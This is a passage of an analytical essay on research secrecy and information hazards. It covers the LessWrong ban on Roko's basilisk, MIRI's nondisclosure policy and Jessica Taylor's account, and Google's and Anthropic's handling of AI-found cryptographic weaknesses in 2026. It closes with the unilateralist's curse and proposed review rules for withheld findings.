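Roko's argument is unsound, so the fear it caused was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which covers only true information. Someone who fears a false threat needs to hear why it is false. Under the ban, an anxious reader who had seen the argument elsewhere could not ask on LessWrong what was wrong with it, and the people best able to answer could not reply there publicly.

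Yudkowsky withheld even the refutation because he thought that experts should not explain why a hazardous proposal fails, since someone might use the explanation to repair it. That rule is sensible for a faulty weapon design, where the repaired version could kill people and most readers lose nothing by never seeing the flaw, but it is a poor rule for the basilisk, because the readers themselves were at risk and the refutation protected them. Someone who has decided never to give in to such threats is also protected against many of the variants that worried Yudkowsky.

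The ban also misled outsiders. When a moderator suppresses an idea, readers can only guess whether the moderator found it dangerous, foolish or embarrassing, and they tend to find danger more interesting. Bensinger blamed much of the mythology on the forum's policy, which for years gave members little chance to explain what they thought.

### Secrecy as a research policy at MIRI

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", reversing the usual presumption in favour of publication. Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them,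 usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

Soares mainly worried that a better theory of alignment might also help people build powerful AI sooner, and that nobody could tell in advance which insights would do so. He thought an alignment insight like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a computer's calculations without making them faster, would be safe to share widely. But an insight might instead resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning even though it cannot recognise a picture of a cat by itself. Unlike publishing a result, withholding one was a decision MIRI could later reverse.

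He also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. Those who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. If so, openness had been causing a kind of deliberate ignorance inside the institute, and secrecy reduced it. But the evidence came from the researchers' own impressions, and a quiet retreat with colleagues may help people think for other reasons.

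Soares also thought outsiders would lose little. He likened MIRI's early ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations. But this is hard to reconcile with his main worry, since ideas too confused to help other safety researchers seem unlikely to help anyone build a powerful AI. Both claims can hold only if a few half-formed ideas might prove important years later. MIRI had misjudged such risks before, or at least been very cautious. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to check that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and by Soares's own account practical AI researchers had no use for it.

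Soares acknowledged that withholding research would make it harder for MIRI to recruit researchers, get useful criticism, persuade donors that its work deserved support, and collaborate with outsiders studying the same problems. The longer MIRI waited to publish, the more likely it became that someone else would waste time rediscovering its results. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought that faster research would outweigh them, a forecast outsiders could not check without seeing the research.

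### Jessica Taylor's account

Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her account covers the secrecy before the formal policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021; CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected training organisation), she wrote that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might have had to reveal that it existed. Researchers were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects.

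She also says that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, arguing that discussing the question seriously would bring it sooner. When she doubted that it would come soon, someone in the community told her she must think she was better at reasoning than Yudkowsky. If she is right, secrecy encouraged deference, because people who could not see the evidence had to rely on the reputation of those who claimed to have it.

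In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic episode and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she could destroy the world through subtle movements of her mind. She connects this belief with more than a year in which people had encouraged her to think that even a blog post might be catastrophic. In a second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she says that MIRI's leaders treated the mathematics of extortion between agents as too hazardous to share, in line with Yudkowsky's reaction to Roko. She also recalls that an acquaintance outside MIRI cited an "infohazard" and made her promise secrecy before explaining how a member of the wider community had died. Taylor later concluded that the label had helped conceal the circumstances of the death.

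Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a prominent writer in the same community, disputed Taylor's explanation. He blamed a social circle outside MIRI that he said encouraged distrust of MIRI and the use of psychedelic drugs. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Taylor replied that she had taken such drugs before she knew the circle's central figure well, and that he was one minor influence among many. Two other people who had experienced psychosis and knew him also denied that he was the main cause.

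Soares thought Taylor was reporting her memories truthfully but had misunderstood several conversations. He recalled that researchers themselves had wanted closed projects and had argued at length over whether even the list of participants should be private. He had told them to bring problems to him so that they could get back to work. Taylor remembered managers announcing the rule at a meeting. She said she had objected and that they might then have changed it.

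Her account cannot establish that secrecy made her ill, because she had also lost sleep, taken drugs and become afraid of the people around her, and the participants still disagree about what they said in private. But her criticism of the secrecy does not depend on what caused her illness. She argued that the information needed to judge whether the rules were necessary was itself secret. A researcher who suspected a rule was excessive could not look at the projects it protected, and asking about them broke the rule. The ban on asking also seems to have protected very little, since a rival who found out that a researcher had a secret project would have learned nothing about how to build an AI.

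People outside MIRI have made similar complaints. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes information hazards as a major obstacle to sound reasoning among the movement's biosecurity researchers. Someone who cannot show an idea to critics is likely to overrate its novelty and power, and then become even more certain that it must stay secret. People can also gain prestige by claiming to have a dangerous insight that nobody may examine.

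An organisation can reduce this problem by publishing its rules on secrecy without revealing the secrets themselves. In July 2022 the AI company Conjecture published its internal policy on hazardous information, partly to encourage accountability. Outsiders can now point out flaws in the policy and ask whether the company follows it, but they still cannot tell whether a particular secret deserves protection.

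## AI findings that laboratories withheld or stopped pursuing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that writes text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and disinformation. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November. By then, two computer science graduates had built their own copy, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

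Most of the findings laboratories withheld in 2026 concerned cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. Google proved it had a result without revealing the method. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published some results after private warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI reported others only to the US government, which then asked for a halt to the research. Anthropic also let an outside evaluator publish a conclusion about Anthropic's progress but removed much of the evidence.

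### Google's proof without a method

Google's finding came from a quantum computing researcher, not an AI model, but it was the year's first test of secrecy about code-breaking. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any practical time. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, though nobody has built one. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of quantum information. Google's attack needs about 1,200. Engineers are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines. They need to know how large a machine would be dangerous to decide how fast to move.

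In mid-2025 Craig Gidney of Google found a way to cut the computing resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects bitcoin and much web traffic, by about a factor of ten. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections, he writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He thought it unlikely but possible that a quantum computer capable of such attacks would exist within a few years, in which case some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time.

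The paper that followed in March, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), argued that it was now "prudent to stop publishing details of improved quantum cryptanalysis". Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the software's owner has had time to fix it, but nobody can fix a cryptocurrency quickly. Google also could not announce its estimate without evidence, because an unsupported claim could itself damage confidence in these currencies. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) urged other teams to withhold their methods too, and said that Google had consulted the US government.

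Google's solution was a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a simple example from the security company Trail of Bits, someone feeds two secret numbers into a program that adds them. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret input was its quantum circuit, the list of operations that a quantum computer would carry out. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the resources the circuit used. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all those tests only about once in 8,000 attempts, so passing them was strong evidence that the circuit worked.

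The program Google published for checking its proof had errors. In April, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) described a forged proof that passed Google's original check. The forgery appeared to show a circuit that used none of the most resource-intensive operations, which is impossible. Google corrected the program, and the forgery did not affect Google's scientific claims, but anyone who relied on the proof in the first two weeks was relying on faulty software. According to Trail of Bits, such proofs shift the need for trust from scientific experts to programmers and cryptographers. Trail of Bits found the errors only because Google had published the program with good instructions, and outsiders could not check the secret part of the work in the same way.

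### How the secret came out

On 1 June, the French researcher Schrottenloher (2026) published his own circuit in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It needs about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. He also released his code, following the field's usual practice of making results reproducible. Google's algorithm had stayed secret for about nine weeks after its announcement on 31 March, although Bischoff writes that it was only a few days.

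Schrottenloher's independent rediscovery was particularly easy and needed no leak, because Google's team had already published most of what it was keeping secret. About four months before the announcement, the team had described the key technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and Gidney says the team knew that a careful reader could combine the two.

The announcement may also have helped Schrottenloher. The technique was public for four months before March without anyone else announcing such a circuit, and then one appeared within nine weeks. He might have started anyway, but Gidney thinks that knowing a solution exists can be enough to let someone find it, which would make the announcement an idea hazard. Gidney also expected secrecy to attract attention, as LessWrong's ban had, and guessed that it could multiply the number of people working on the problem by a hundred.

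An open contest to improve the circuit soon drew more than a hundred participants, who worked with AI agents and published each advance for others to build on. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry scored less than half of Google's figure on a combined measure of qubits and resource-intensive operations, where lower is better. The comparison is inexact because the two circuits do slightly different jobs, but a version closer to Google's also used fewer qubits and fewer of these operations. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's.

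Google's secrecy therefore gave at most nine weeks of protection against an attack that nobody had the machine to run. It also did little harm, since defenders had the resource estimates from the first day. Gidney now thinks that the benefits of such proofs are negligible and that researchers should "just publish openly". He adds that criminals or governments can learn from a proof exactly whom to coerce for the method. His conclusion is convincing for results built from published techniques, but a finding that depends on an unpublished idea could stay secret for longer.

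### Publication after a private warning

Anthropic took a more traditional approach in July, when it published results on HAWK and AES after private warnings. HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures. AES is a cipher used worldwide, but Anthropic's result concerned a version with fewer rounds of scrambling. Publication therefore put little existing data at risk and let cryptographers examine the results.

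The stakes were higher on 30 November, when Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. A practical attack would have meant that engineers were replacing one vulnerable system with another. Anthropic briefed many cryptographers in advance, and one of them, Charles Hoskinson, wanted to be able to prove later that he had known. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that Hoskinson posted a hash of the main paper's title, a digital fingerprint that does not show the text. Michael DeBono then used AI models to generate plausible titles until one had the same hash.

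The leak caused little trouble because the papers came out shortly afterwards, but it shows what readers can conclude from a fragment. Aaronson, a leading theorist of quantum computing, wrote, based on the title, that some of the main post-quantum methods "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", although he added that the attack was apparently impractical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of outside cryptographers, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* almost at once. The panel found that the attack does not break the two main US standards, but expected it to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

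Anthropic's briefings had to stay confidential only until publication, unlike the H5N1 papers under the NSABB's failed plan for controlled access. After publication, everyone could check both Anthropic's result and the panel's opinion of it.

### Weaknesses reported only to the government

Two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency and two other federal agencies said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not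 name the affected systems and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

Keeping the attack methods secret for a while makes sense because attackers who learned them now could use them against everyone who had not finished replacing the older cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to convert their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, but most organisations will take longer. A draft federal plan cited by Long and colleagues would discourage the older cryptography only after 2030 and forbid it only after 2035. The danger would be greatest if the attacks run on ordinary computers, as the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects from the wording of the official guidance, because attackers would not have to wait for a quantum computer.

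But secrecy is unlikely to last throughout that migration. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Reuters, in Geo News, 2026) cites estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies and the government had been discussing the problem since the summer. If the estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory that looked for the same weaknesses could find them by early 2027 and may have found them already. Keeping the methods secret can then protect only the first months of a migration that takes years. The public warning helps throughout because it persuades people to start sooner.

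The warning urged people to hurry but did not explain the problem, so they guessed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the hints that experts posted. Matthew Prince, whose internet company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both main older families of public-key encryption were affected. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", a word with a different meaning in cryptography than in everyday use. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the announcement. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and cause outages in important systems.

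The agencies could have reduced the guessing by naming the affected systems and roughly estimating the cost of an attack. This would have created an attention hazard, since an official statement would have been more useful to a rival than a rumour. But after a week of fairly specific rumours the extra danger was smaller, and administrators still did not know which systems to replace first.

Secrecy also prevents anyone independent from saying how serious the weaknesses are. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know have agreed to stay silent and would lose access to later findings if they spoke. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly, and he wants the civilian standards agency, NIST, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. Outside reviewers assessed the significance of the lattice papers almost at once, but for the unpublished findings the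 public has only the word of the companies that made them and of the NSA, whose work includes breaking codes.

### The halt to AI research on cryptography

VandeHei reported in Axios on 6 December that the Trump administration had also asked the laboratories to pause this work and that it was "unclear if all did". Two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request, and that Google's cryptography research had been at a standstill since November. One of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats the Reuters report as settling whether all the companies paused. That report is more specific than the Axios one, but none of the companies has publicly confirmed it, and the joint statement mentions restrictions on access and on what the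 models may do, but not a pause.

The halt is deliberate ignorance, although the companies adopted it at someone else's request. It leaves nothing to leak, which matters because intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the government should make decisions about such research.

The problem with the argument is that a halt in America does not stop anyone else. If a foreign laboratory has an 80% chance of finding a particular weakness by itself, theft gives it something it would never otherwise have had in only 20% of cases. In the other 80%, a halt may let attackers learn of the weakness before defenders do. Theft could still bring an attack forward by months, which matters during a migration, so a short halt might be worthwhile while people replace the most important systems. It becomes harder to justify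 the longer it lasts.

The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Its inclusion is surprising because the two companies behind the statement had reportedly stopped their research. Christopher Soghoian made the same point to Reuters, saying "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Google's nine weeks of secrecy partly support this argument, but Schrottenloher needed published papers and his own skill, whereas the newer findings came from unreleased AI models that few organisations can match. However, two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. If they found the same ones, a third company with a similar model could probably find them too.

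The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at important findings. One of Reuters' sources said that foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The agency has a conflict of interest, because it can use weaknesses that others have not repaired for spying. Outsiders have little evidence of its motives besides its public call for everyone to change their encryption. That call counts against the worst suspicions, because a successful migration would make the weaknesses useless to the agency too.

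### The unilateralist's curse

Central control addresses a problem that arises when several people hold the same dangerous finding, because any one of them can disclose it even if the rest object. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

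The risk that a finding is wrongly disclosed grows with the number of laboratories that hold it, even if all of them are careful. Suppose three laboratories decide independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose. The chance that at least one discloses is 27% (1 − 0.9³). With ten laboratories it is 65%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that holders give weight to what the others think, for example by voting. If the three laboratories disclose only when at least two favor disclosure, the chance of a wrong disclosure falls to 2.8%.

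In reality the laboratories' decisions would not be independent, because their staff read the same papers and share many opinions. If the laboratories always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong disclosure would be 10% with or without a vote.

The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too much secrecy. If any of three holders can block publication, and each independently has a 10% chance of blocking a finding that should be published, the finding stays secret 27% of the time. Letting the NSA review findings first and make the final decision protects against one reckless laboratory, but it gives an interested party sole power to veto publication. A vote among several bodies with different interests would protect against both reckless publication and unjustified secrecy.

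Schrottenloher knew that Google's nine authors had decided against publishing their circuit, and he published his own without discussing their arguments in detail. Bostrom and his colleagues would have wanted him to take the Google authors' caution seriously. He could reasonably have answered that the main ingredients were already in print and that the next careful reader could have done the same.

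### A redacted assessment of AI research

On 5 November, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

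Readers can therefore see the estimate but cannot judge how well the best evidence supports it. They also cannot tell how much the redactions protect the public and how much they protect Anthropic. Helping every developer move faster might be dangerous, as the company suggests, but Anthropic would also lose its lead, and the same redaction prevents both outcomes. Bostrom's categories of development hazard and competitiveness hazard would both apply.

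This arrangement is still better than keeping the evidence secret from all outsiders. METR saw the hidden evidence and contradicted the company, saying that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A second evaluator with the same access could give readers some idea of how much the estimate depends on METR's judgement. No independent evaluator outside the government has publicly reported reviewing the unpublished cryptographic weaknesses.

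### Rules for reviewing a decision to withhold

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a code for safety researchers that includes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for judging claims that a result is an information hazard. Researchers could still withhold a result, but they would have to log the decision, submit it to review and accept a time limit.

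A log would have shown how long the companies knew about the weaknesses before the public heard anything, which is missing from the joint statement. A laboratory could keep such a log without revealing the secret by publishing a fingerprint of each entry, as Hoskinson did with the title, and releasing the entry itself later. It would need to add a long string of random characters to the entry before making the fingerprint, so that nobody could find the text by guessing.

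Review is harder to arrange, because safety researchers seldom check one another's results even when these are public. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified the papers alone. Laboratories also have a reason to wait, since the first to open its secrets to reviewers risks leaks that its competitors avoid. A funder or government could remove that disadvantage by requiring all laboratories to undergo review.

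A time limit forces a laboratory to justify again its decision to withhold a finding or halt research. A sensible first review date for the cryptographic weaknesses would be mid-2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own vulnerable systems. Reviewers could then ask how many other organisations had done the same and whether anyone else had found the weaknesses. The halt in research needs an earlier review date because each month gives foreign laboratories more time to find the next weakness first.
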